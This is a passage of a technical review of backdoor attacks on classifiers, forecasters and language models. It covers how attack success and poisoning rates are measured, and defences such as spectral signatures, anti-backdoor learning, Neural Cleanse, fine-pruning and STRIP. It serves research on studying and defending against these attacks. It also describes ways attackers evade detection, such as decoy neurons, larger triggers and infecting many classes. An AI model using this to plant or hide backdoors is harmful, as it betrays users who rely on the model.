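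The first step also gives a reason to doubt the third. Specialists can read a series that other people can't, and they are often the people who see it. Cardiologists, for example, read heart traces every day. If a heartbeat's tallest spike spans one millivolt, TSBA's cap allows a change of 0.1 millivolts. A rise of that size in one segment of the trace is among the signs doctors use to diagnose a heart attack. TSBA's actual triggers on the ECG5000 heart traces were much smaller, averaging 1.1% of the range, so a cardiologist might well miss them. Repeating the test by Qi and colleagues with cardiologists and a mixture of clean and altered traces would show whether they do.

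Electricity grid operators have similar knowledge and would question solar output at midnight or a power station that changed its output faster than its turbines allow. GridTroj's attacker seems to expect this, because the attack keeps its false curves physically plausible.

Lin and colleagues have a stronger argument when nobody looks at the data. PEMS03 has 358 sensors and 26,208 time steps, or about 9.4 million readings, and no traffic engineer will read them all. But the obstacle is the amount of data, not its unreadability. The same obstacle applies to a collection of a million photographs, so it doesn't support a special rule for time series.

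Readings from different sensors must also be consistent with each other, so a defender can check them without relying on human judgement or a general anomaly detector. For example, two traffic sensors on a stretch of road with no exits should record similar counts, say about 300 vehicles every five minutes during the evening rush. If an attacker holds the second sensor's count near 200 for the seven steps of a target pattern, it will total about 700 fewer vehicles than the first. Each false count may look ordinary by itself, but the two sensors' counts can't both be right unless traffic is piling up between them.

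Such a check could detect BackTime because the attack alters only 30% of the channels and targets the times that are hardest to forecast. These times probably include sudden changes in traffic, when a false curve that stays close to an old reading would differ most from the neighbouring sensors. GDN, which uses the relationships between channels, did better than USAD on all five datasets in the original test. Its best result was on Weather, where physical laws relate some of the measurements, such as temperature, humidity and dew point. This is only weak evidence that stricter checks would work better, because the differences are small and GDN learns the relationships from data instead of applying known laws.

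An attacker could respond by altering all the related sensors consistently, but that requires more access and some knowledge of the system. It also conflicts with the aim of changing only a few channels, which Lin and colleagues treat as a separate requirement.

### Normal behaviour without the trigger

Model owners usually check behavioural stealth by measuring accuracy on clean data, but this can miss a backdoor that is activated by accident. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang et al., 2021) proposed the false trigger rate to measure that risk in text. Among inputs that contain only part of the trigger, it is the share that still get the target label.

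Suppose the trigger is "My cousin collects old maps" and the words "my cousin" are enough to activate the backdoor 80% of the time. If one review in a thousand contains those words, the backdoor changes at most 0.08% of labels. Nobody would notice this in a test of clean accuracy, but a company that classifies a million reviews a day could get up to 800 wrong labels a day, all on reviews with the same phrase. A complaint from one of those reviewers might expose the attack.

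Attackers can reduce the risk by also training the model on samples that contain incomplete or incorrect triggers but keep their correct labels. Nguyen and Tran did something similar for images by training their classifiers to ignore a trigger made for a different image.

The same risk applies to time series. Meng and colleagues chose pulses for their attack on brain recordings partly because such interference is common there. The trigger therefore looks like ordinary interference, but real interference might then activate the backdoor with no attacker present. In forecasting, Lin and colleagues assume that BackTime's backdoor activates only when a window contains the whole trigger. Measuring the false trigger rate on windows that contain only part of it would test this assumption.

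A model can also pass every test of its outputs and still have unusual internal representations. Tajalli and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how distinctly image classifiers represent clean and poisoned training images. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two kinds form separate groups. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where a classifier without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 94.7%.

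| Attack | Poisoning rate (% of images) | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | PSNR of test images | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 5 | 94.5 | 100 | 25.8 | 0.507 |
| BppAttack | 5 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 40.5 | 0.500 |
| Adap-Patch | 5 | 93.9 | 30.1 | 18.2 | 0.254 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3 | 94.5 | 92.2 | 18.2 | 0.050 |

BppAttack barely changes the images or the clean accuracy, but the network separates its poisoned images from clean ones almost as sharply as it does for a visible patch. Adap-Patch was designed to avoid this separation. At the lower poisoning rate, it works well and barely raises the silhouette score, but its triggers change the test images much more than BppAttack's do. At the higher rate, its fairly low score is harder to interpret because the attack mostly fails. Tajalli and colleagues warn that poisoned images may stay close to clean ones simply because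 the network never learned the backdoor.

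## How success is measured, and why the numbers do not compare

Jiang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 52% for a trigger made of a fixed segment at the start of each series, tested with one classifier (a TCN) on BirdChicken, a dataset with two classes. Depending on which recordings they counted, this could mean that the attack works about half the time or that the trigger does almost nothing.

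### What a useless trigger would score

Suppose a share $q$ of the test inputs already belongs to the target class, and a researcher adds the trigger to every test input. The model gives the target label to a share $a$ of the inputs that belong to the target class and a share $r$ of those that don't. Then

$$\text{ASR} = q\,a + (1-q)\,r$$

Without a backdoor, the TCN classified 96% of BirdChicken recordings correctly. If the two classes are equally common and the trigger has no effect, $a$ is about 0.96 and $r$ about 0.04, so ASR is 50%. If the researcher leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, ASR for the same trigger is just $r$, or about 4%.

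Let $b$ be the score of a useless trigger. The share of the remaining inputs that the trigger wins over is roughly

$$\frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

For an ASR of 52%, this is 4% if $b$ is 50%, but 50% if $b$ is 4%.

Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they excluded recordings that already belonged to the target class, but their other results suggest that they did. One defence they tried, which removes suspicious neurons, cut the ASR of both segment triggers to below 2%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. If target-class recordings had been counted, ASR on BirdChicken would have stayed near 50% however well the defence worked. The segment triggers also had an ASR between 42.5% and 58.4% on datasets with eight and ten classes, where a useless trigger would score only about 10% even if those recordings were counted. The 52% on BirdChicken therefore probably reflects a real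 but unreliable backdoor.

The attack success rate on BirdChicken is also imprecise. The dataset has 40 recordings, of which perhaps 20 belong to the non-target class. With a sample of 20, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points.

Leaving out the target class doesn't bring the baseline close to zero if the classifier is poor. On KickvsPunch, which also has two classes, untampered classifiers were right only 51% to 54% of the time. If their errors are evenly split, they already give the target label to nearly half of the recordings from the other class. In that case, the fixed segment's ASR of 53% to 55% means that it switched between 7% and 17% of the other class's remaining recordings to the target label.

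The defence results are harder to explain on this dataset. A classifier that is right half the time and almost never gives the target label to the other class must assign nearly every recording the non-target label. Perhaps Jiang and colleagues counted only recordings classified correctly before they added the trigger, which would be a third definition of ASR.

Two control measurements would settle most of these doubts. The first is how often an untampered model gives the target label to triggered inputs. Meng and colleagues measured this for their pulses in brain recordings, and it matters most for triggers computed from the model's gradients, such as FreqBack's. The second is how often the backdoored model gives the target label to inputs without the trigger. This exposes a model that gives every input the same label, as a network in Dong and colleagues' tests apparently did when its ASR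 reached 100%.

### One target label or many

In most attacks, the attacker wants every triggered input to get the same label. Huang and colleagues ran both this test and their harder one, in which each input's target was a random label other than its true one. The table compares the results for TSBA and FreqBack, averaged over five classifiers. The third column gives the ASR of a classifier whose answers are unrelated to the assigned labels, which is one divided by the number of classes.

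| Dataset | Classes | Unrelated answers (%) | TSBA, random targets (%) | TSBA, one target (%) | FreqBack, random targets (%) | FreqBack, one target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 4 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 99.5 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| UWave | 8 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 99.0 | 91.1 | 97.1 |

With random targets, TSBA succeeds about as often as it would if the classifier's answers were unrelated to the target. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the generator's limited knowledge of the target label, but the generator's only input is the series, so the trigger can't carry any information about which label the attacker wants. FreqBack avoids this problem by computing each trigger for a given label. TSBA did much better on Eye (78.5%), probably because that dataset has only two classes, eyes open and eyes closed. Each recording therefore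 has only one wrong label, and the generator can learn to push every series towards it.

The random-target test fairly measures whether an attacker can choose the outcome at will, but an attacker who only ever wants one outcome does not need to pass it. With one target, TSBA was slightly ahead of FreqBack on UWave. When Jiang and colleagues tested TSBA on UWave with data poisoning alone, its ASR averaged 72.9% over three classifiers. TSBA therefore has published averages of 11.8%, 72.9% and 99.0% on UWave, each correct for its own test setup.

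The number of test inputs also differs between the two tests. On Epilepsy, Huang and colleagues' ASRs with random targets are all multiples of 1/55, within rounding, and those with one target are multiples of 1/42. This is probably because 13 of the 55 test recordings already belonged to the target class and were excluded from the one-target test. The one-target ASRs therefore seem to have a low baseline, but each recording accounts for 2.4 percentage points, so gaps of a few points between attacks mean little on this dataset.

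The choice of when to stop training can also inflate an attack's measured success. Jiang and colleagues stopped when both ASR and clean accuracy were at their best on the validation data. An attacker who controls training can do this, but the victim of a poisoned dataset can't measure ASR without knowing the trigger. If they applied the same rule to the data-poisoning version of TSBA, its average ASR of 81.6% is probably somewhat too high.

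### Scoring models that write

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the target label. A language model's reply can contain part of the attacker's text, or express the attacker's idea in other words, so researchers need a rule for which replies count as successes. They usually search the reply for a string, measure a rise in perplexity, or use another model to judge the reply.

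Searching a model's output for a string takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it. It works well when the backdoor makes the model insert one exact phrase, although it also counts replies that quote the phrase in order to reject it. It works less well for a behaviour such as refusing, which researchers often detect with a list of typical phrases. A search for "I can't help" misses "That isn't something I'll assist with" and counts "I can't help admiring the design" as a refusal.

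Perplexity suits a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, because gibberish has no fixed string to search for. A rise of 50, the threshold Souly and colleagues used, could mean that the typical probability of each token has dropped from one in ten to one in sixty. But a model that repeats one word forever has very low perplexity, so an attack that caused this would appear to have failed. A good answer can also have high perplexity, for example if it is a list of unusual surnames.

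Averaging perplexity across replies can also mislead, because one extreme reply can raise the average sharply. If nine replies have a perplexity of 10 and a tenth has 2,000, the average is 209, far above any reasonable threshold, even though the model behaved normally nine times out of ten. The share of replies that cross the threshold would be closer in meaning to an ASR.

A judge model reads each reply and decides whether it shows the behaviour, for example whether it really complies with a harmful request. It can recognise paraphrases, which a string search can't, but it makes mistakes of its own. It may accept a reply that opens with "Sure, here are the steps" and then gives no usable steps. Say the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures. If the true ASR is $p$, the measured one is

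$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a backdoor that never works scores 5% and one that always works scores 90%. Researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people label a sample of the replies, and then correct the score. The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model, which may not hold if one model's writing style makes the judge more likely to count its replies as successes.

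Under all three rules, the ASR also depends on how many replies the researcher draws per prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If each reply has a 20% chance of showing the behaviour, independently of the others, a researcher who draws one reply per prompt reports an ASR of 20%, while one who draws ten and counts a prompt as successful if any of them shows the behaviour reports 89%.

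### What attack error leaves out

Evaluators of forecasting models report attack error, which is in the units of the data. BackTime's attack error was 17.52 on PEMS03, which contains vehicle counts, and 1.41 on ETTm1, which contains transformer readings, so the two numbers can't show where the attack worked better. On weather data, the average may even mix degrees, percentages and units of pressure, so that the channels with the largest numbers dominate it.

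Papers can report errors on different scales even when they use the same dataset. On ETTh1, BackTime's attack error is 0.750 in *BadTime*'s test with one forecasting model and 2.74 in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two tests used different forecast lengths and target patterns, but much of the gap is probably because only one set of errors is in standard deviations.

Attack error can also be low without a backdoor. Take a model with no backdoor and let $e$ be the average distance between its forecast and the true future, and $d$ the average distance between the true future and the target pattern. By the triangle inequality, its attack error must lie in the range

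$$|d - e| \;\le\; \text{MAE}_A \;\le\; d + e$$

If a traffic model is typically wrong by 17 vehicles and the target pattern is 20 vehicles away from the real traffic, this range runs from 3 to 37. An attack error of 17 would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor. A target farther from the true future gives a clearer test, because the lower end of the range rises with $d$.

The best check is to give the same triggered inputs to an untampered model. Write $A_{00}$ for the attack error of an untampered model without the trigger, $A_{01}$ for the same model with the trigger, and $A_{11}$ for the backdoored model with the trigger. The total reduction then splits into two parts:

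$$A_{00} - A_{11} = (A_{00} - A_{01}) + (A_{01} - A_{11})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the trigger's values on any model, and only the second is the effect of the backdoor. If the three errors were 36, 26 and 18, the total reduction would be 18 points, but 10 of those would occur without the poisoned training. Lin and colleagues' main results compare $A_{00}$ with $A_{11}$, so they can't separate the two effects.

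The measured error also depends on which forecast steps are averaged. BackTime's pattern comes right after the trigger, so it occupies the nearest steps, which are usually the easiest to forecast. Liu and colleagues move the pattern to later steps and score only those. Suppose a 12-step forecast is off by 20 vehicles at each of the pattern's seven steps and by 10 at each of the other five. The average error is 20 over the pattern alone and 15.8 over all 12 steps. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader can't compare the results without knowing which one the researchers made.

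Neither clean error nor attack error measures forecasts for the unattacked channels when the trigger is present. Clean error covers only trigger-free inputs, and attack error should cover only the channels under attack. If a trigger on 30 road sensors also ruined the forecasts for the other 70, both errors could still be low. A separate error for the unattacked channels on triggered inputs would reveal the damage.

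There is still no threshold for success. One possible standard is that the model predicts the false curve about as accurately as it predicts real data. BackTime meets this standard on PEMS03, where the attack error of 17.52 is slightly below the clean error of 18.23. It falls short on the other four datasets in Lin and colleagues' main results, by the widest margin on Weather, where the attack error is 15.49 and the clean error is 8.43. The standard is somewhat lenient, since a smooth artificial curve should be easier to predict than real traffic. Researchers could also apply it to each window and report the share of triggered windows that pass, which would give forecasting something like an ASR. GridTroj's evaluation instead measures the extra cost of running the power grid. This is closer to what an attacker cares about, but the result depends on the simulated grid and the program that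 manages it.

### Three poisoning rates

Gu and colleagues' digit attack still worked when 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, and BackTime poisons 3% of time steps. The first figure is a share of images, the second is a number of documents, and the third is a share of time steps, so we can't conclude from them that images need the most poison.

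BackTime's rate is the least clear. Each attack overwrites 11 steps, four for the trigger and seven for the target pattern. Lin and colleagues attack at the 3% of time steps with the highest forecast error, which suggests that the rate is the share of steps where an attack starts. It could also be the share of all steps that contain altered values. The table shows both readings for a series with 10,000 time steps and 100 channels, 30 of them under attack. A window has 24 steps, so a block of 11 altered steps touches 34 windows.

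| | If 3% counts starting points | If 3% counts altered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks inserted | 300 | 27 |
| Time steps altered | up to 3,300 (33%) | 297 (3%) |
| Single readings altered | up to 99,000 (9.9%) | 8,910 (0.9%) |
| Windows with an altered reading | up to all 9,977 | up to 918 (9.2%) |

The figures in the middle column are upper limits because the attacks may overlap. Times that are hard to forecast tend to cluster, as when traffic suddenly builds up, so the real share of altered steps could be well below 33%. Even so, the two readings describe very different attacks. An attacker who rewrites a third of the time steps in 30% of the channels has extraordinary access, while 27 brief disturbances in 10,000 steps could pass for sensor faults.

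The ranking of the attacks also depends on the unit used to measure poisoning. In Gu and colleagues' single-pixel attack, 10% of the images have one of their 784 pixels altered, which is about 0.013% of all pixel values. BackTime reports a rate less than a third as high, but even on the lower reading it alters about 70 times that share of its values. However, counting values leaves out the wrong labels, which Gu and colleagues' attack depends on as much as the altered pixels.

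For a clean-label attack, the poisoning rate is more informative as a share of the target class than as a share of the dataset, because the attacker can only poison examples from that class. An attacker who adds triggers to 850 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has poisoned 1.7% of the dataset but 17% of the target class.

Whether to report the amount of poisoned data as a number or a percentage depends on which one limits the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and the size of the dataset hardly did. The same 250 documents had about the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data. Forecasting papers report percentages, so the same 3% means more attacks in a longer series. Finding out whether the number or the percentage matters in forecasting would require lengthening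 the series while keeping the number of attacks fixed.

None of these units measures how hard it is to insert the poisoned data. Anyone can publish a web page, and a patient attacker can get 250 of them into a dataset without much special access, but changing the readings of 30 road sensors at chosen moments requires control of the sensors or of the files that store their data.

### One protocol for several kinds of data

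Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, tried to remove some of these differences by running similar experiments on images, text, sound and graphs (networks of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule). In these experiments, the attacker can only poison data and knows nothing about the model. For images, text and sound, they varied the size and position of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and compared a BadNets-style attack, which changes the labels, with a clean-label attack. For graphs, they used attacks designed for graphs.

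The image experiments used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), and two convolutional networks. The trigger was a square of random pixel values, 4, 8 or 12 pixels wide, in one of four positions. When the poisoned images were also relabelled, 300 of them out of 50,000 were enough for an ASR of 100% on both datasets. The clean-label attack did poorly on Fashion-MNIST and much better on CIFAR-10. Koffas and colleagues suggest that this is because CIFAR-10 images have three colour channels, so a square of the same width contains three times as many values. That is plausible, but Fashion-MNIST is also easier to classify. The networks classified about 94% of its images correctly, compared with between 85% and 90% for CIFAR-10. If a class is easy to recognise from its own features, a network is less likely to rely on the trigger, as Turner and colleagues also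 argued.

The attacks on text inserted one to four words from a short list, including "mythology" and "sparkles", into news articles (AG News) or film reviews (IMDB). They poisoned about 0.25% to 1% of the training texts. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of trigger words. It rose almost linearly for a network that averages its features over the whole text before classifying it, as expected, because each extra trigger word adds about the same amount to the average. The best position for the trigger depended on the network. At the end of a film review, the trigger worked best on a network that used pretrained word vectors and worst on one that learned its own.

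The clean-label attack was more effective on IMDB than on AG News, but two of the problems described above affect this comparison. IMDB has two classes and AG News has four, so if the classes are equally common, the same poisoning rate covers twice as large a share of the target class on AG News. This should have helped the attack on AG News, which makes its weaker result there more surprising. But the published formula for ASR divides by the number of poisoned inputs, which may or may not include inputs from the target class. If it does, a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on IMDB and 25% on AG News, which would account for some of the attack's apparent advantage on IMDB.

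Sound is the closest of the four to a numerical time series. The trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds, in recordings of single spoken words. The researchers converted each sound wave into a table of the strength of different frequency bands over time before giving it to the classifiers. A short tone in such a table looks rather like a patch in an image, so the sound experiments can't show how a classifier would respond to a trigger in raw sensor readings.

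Koffas and colleagues conclude that, across the four kinds of data, larger triggers work better in most cases and clean-label attacks may need a high poisoning rate. These trends can be compared across data types, but the ASRs can't, because the experiments don't hold trigger strength constant. The square covers between 1.6% and 18% of the picture, the trigger words make up at most 2% of the text, and the tone lasts for 2% to 8% of a one-second recording. The datasets, networks and numbers of classes also differ. The effect of trigger position can't be tested on graphs, because their points have no order.

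A model that takes two kinds of data allows a more controlled comparison. *BackdoorVLM* tested image and text triggers on the same model, with the same goal and poisoning rate, so differences in class count or network cannot explain why the text trigger did so much better than the image patch. A difference in trigger strength still might, since the patch worked at a higher poisoning rate. The same test could be done for time series with a forecasting model that also takes text, such as a traffic model that uses written accident reports along with sensor counts.

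## Defences developed for images and text

A defender can act on the training data, during training, on the finished model, or on each input as it arrives. If the attacker controls training, the defender can use only the last two options.

Researchers designed most of the methods below for image classifiers. Each exploits a property of the backdoors known at the time, and attackers have usually responded with backdoors that lack it.

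### Before training: outliers in the features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for images that don't belong with the rest. They found that raw pixels don't reveal the poisoned images, because natural variation hides the trigger. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data and takes the values in one of its later layers as each image's features, $R(x)$. If the network has learned to rely on the trigger, it should represent it strongly there. The defender then works through each class as follows:

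1. Calculate the average feature vector $\bar R$ and subtract it from every image's features.
2. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
3. Give each image the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

4. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

After cleaning every class, the defender trains a new network from scratch.

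Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the clean and poisoned images are far enough apart. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be their average features, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_c - \mu_p\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7$\sigma$ apart, and if 1% is poisoned, they must be at least 24$\sigma$ apart. The method may still work with a smaller gap, since the 6 in the formula is a loose constant, but the formula shows why a small number of poisoned images is harder to find.

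The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The triggers were small marks such as a single pixel.

| Poisoned images | Number added | ASR before (%) | Poisoned images left | ASR after (%) | ASR, untampered network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
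| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Horses labelled "deer" | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Horses labelled "deer" | 500 | 99.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The defence missed the most images when the attack was weakest. That makes sense if the features separate only once the network has learned the trigger. The 57 images it missed were too few to preserve the backdoor.

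The method discards many clean images. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the published algorithm removes images from all ten. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each class, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but it might fall more with a smaller dataset.

Clean-label attacks weakened the spectral signatures defence. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one whose poisoned training images have no visible trigger, and tests the defence on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these was poisoned, even though the defender knew which class to search, because the features of the poisoned and clean images overlapped. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still builds on the method, adapting it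 to models that process program code.

### During training: examples that are too easy

A defender who controls training can also watch how quickly the network learns each example. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and found that the loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

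Removing the images with the lowest loss isn't enough, because the loss on many clean images soon becomes low too. Anti-backdoor learning, or ABL, therefore widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces each example's loss $\ell$ with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

When an example's loss drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while the network learns most poisoned ones so fast that their loss falls below it anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, $\hat D_p$, and trains on the rest, $\hat D_c$, to minimise

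$$\underset{\hat D_c}{\text{mean}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \;-\; \underset{\hat D_p}{\text{mean}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the examples that the defender set aside. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are poisoned, the defender isolates at most 500 of them, and at least 4,500 continue to reinforce the backdoor during training. The unlearning can still outweigh their effect, partly because the formula averages over each group separately, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as each remaining image.

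| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, ABL (%) | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, ABL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Blended picture | 100 | 16.2 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| Input-aware pattern | 100 | 18.5 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Clean-label | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| Average of ten attacks | 97.7 | 7.7 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

ABL's average accuracy was more than four points below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data, although Li and colleagues claim that ABL makes a network as accurate as a clean one. On unpoisoned data, ABL lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on a set of German traffic signs. This matters because the defender doesn't know whether the data are poisoned.

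ABL's main weakness is triggers spread over the whole picture. On the traffic signs, the blended picture still had an ASR of 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that natural images contain similar patterns, so the network doesn't learn the trigger much faster than everything else. Heavy poisoning also weakens ABL. When 70% of the images were poisoned, ASR was 62.3% for the blended picture and 69.4% for the input-aware pattern, but only 5.0% for the patch. Li and colleagues point out that nobody should train on a dataset this heavily poisoned.

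Spectral signatures, also tested as a way to choose the 1% to set aside, worked well on two attacks, including the patch attack, and poorly on the four whose triggers cover the whole image.

### After training: the smallest pattern that forces a class

A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, starts from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class. Making a network classify every image as a "7" normally requires a large change to the images, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor with that target label.

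For each class $y_t$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x\odot(1-m) + p\odot m),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term pushes all the clean images $x$ into class $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The defender adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

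This gives one candidate trigger per class, and the defender looks for one that is unusually small. If $s_t$ is the size of the candidate for class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

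In all six backdoored networks tested, the smallest candidate had an index above 3, while the untampered versions all had an index below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in the YouTube faces network and one class in another network.

To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues put the reconstructed trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the network for one more pass. The table gives trigger sizes in pixels. In the last two rows, an attacker designed the trigger to excite particular neurons.

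| Network | Classes | Real trigger | Reconstructed trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 | 99.9 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 | 97.4 | 0.1 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 97.2 | 6.7 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171 | 97.0 | 6.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9 | 3.7 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6 | 0.0 |

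The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the real one for the defence to work. In the last two networks it was far smaller and in a different part of the picture, yet training against it removed the backdoor. Further training on only clean images left the ASR above 93% in the first four networks.

An attacker can evade the search by using a bigger trigger. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, a square trigger more than 14 pixels wide no longer stood out from the patterns needed for uninfected classes. Infecting many classes also works, because the small triggers are then no longer outliers. On the same network, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search also assumes that a single pattern works on every image, which is not true of sample-specific triggers.

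The outlier test also works only with more than two classes. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both have an index of $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, even if one trigger is much smaller than the other. The test could therefore never flag a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative.

### After training: neurons that clean data never use

*BadNets* had already reported neurons that responded only to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this observation into a defence. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. Pruning stops when the drop in clean accuracy reaches a set limit. With a limit of four points, pruning reduced ASR from 99% to 0% on a face recognition network and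 from 77% to 13% on one that recognises spoken digits.

Liu and colleagues then worked out how an attacker could respond. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons and trains the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then puts the idle neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. On the face network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy fell below 23%.

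One defence is to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because clean images don't activate the backdoor's neurons and so training barely changes them. Pruning removes these neurons. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean images do activate, fine-tuning can change those neurons.

| Network | Attack | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, fine-tuning (%) | ASR, fine-pruning (%) |
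|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Prepared for pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | Prepared for pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Prepared for pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The traffic sign figures are higher partly because that attacker only wanted a wrong answer, so every mistake counted as a success.

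Fine-pruning did much worse in later tests. In the ABL tests, the average ASR after fine-pruning was 75.1% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and 99.98% for the simple BadNets patch. An attack can therefore survive fine-pruning without being designed to. The ABL tests used a narrow network, which may have had few idle neurons to hold the backdoor, so the trigger and the ordinary task probably shared neurons from the start. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-pruning quickly damaged the accuracy of their traffic sign network.

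### At test time: mixing in other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives. It blends the input with clean images (100 in the main tests) and runs the classifier on every blend. If the input is a clean 8, blending it with other digits, such as a 5 or a 3, should make the predictions vary. But if the 8 has a trigger in the corner, the trigger survives the blending and the classifier keeps giving the target label.

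For blend $n$, let $y_{n,i}$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $i$. The input's score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

A low score suggests a trigger. Gao and colleagues describe the score as measuring how much the predicted class varies between blends, but the formula measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend. A model that predicted a different class for every blend with high confidence would also score close to zero. In practice, variation and uncertainty tend to occur together, because the prediction for a mixture of two clean images is usually uncertain.

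The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs, for example so that it rejects 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images for either of two triggers on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of the images with a small square, although Gao and colleagues write that the figure was always below 1%. Trigger size made little difference. When Gao and colleagues laid a faint Hello Kitty picture over whole images, every triggered image still scored lower than every clean one. Earlier work had reported that this kind of trigger could get past Neural Cleanse. The margin was small, since the highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035.

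The check also takes little computation. Ten blends were enough on a traffic sign network, and testing an image took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

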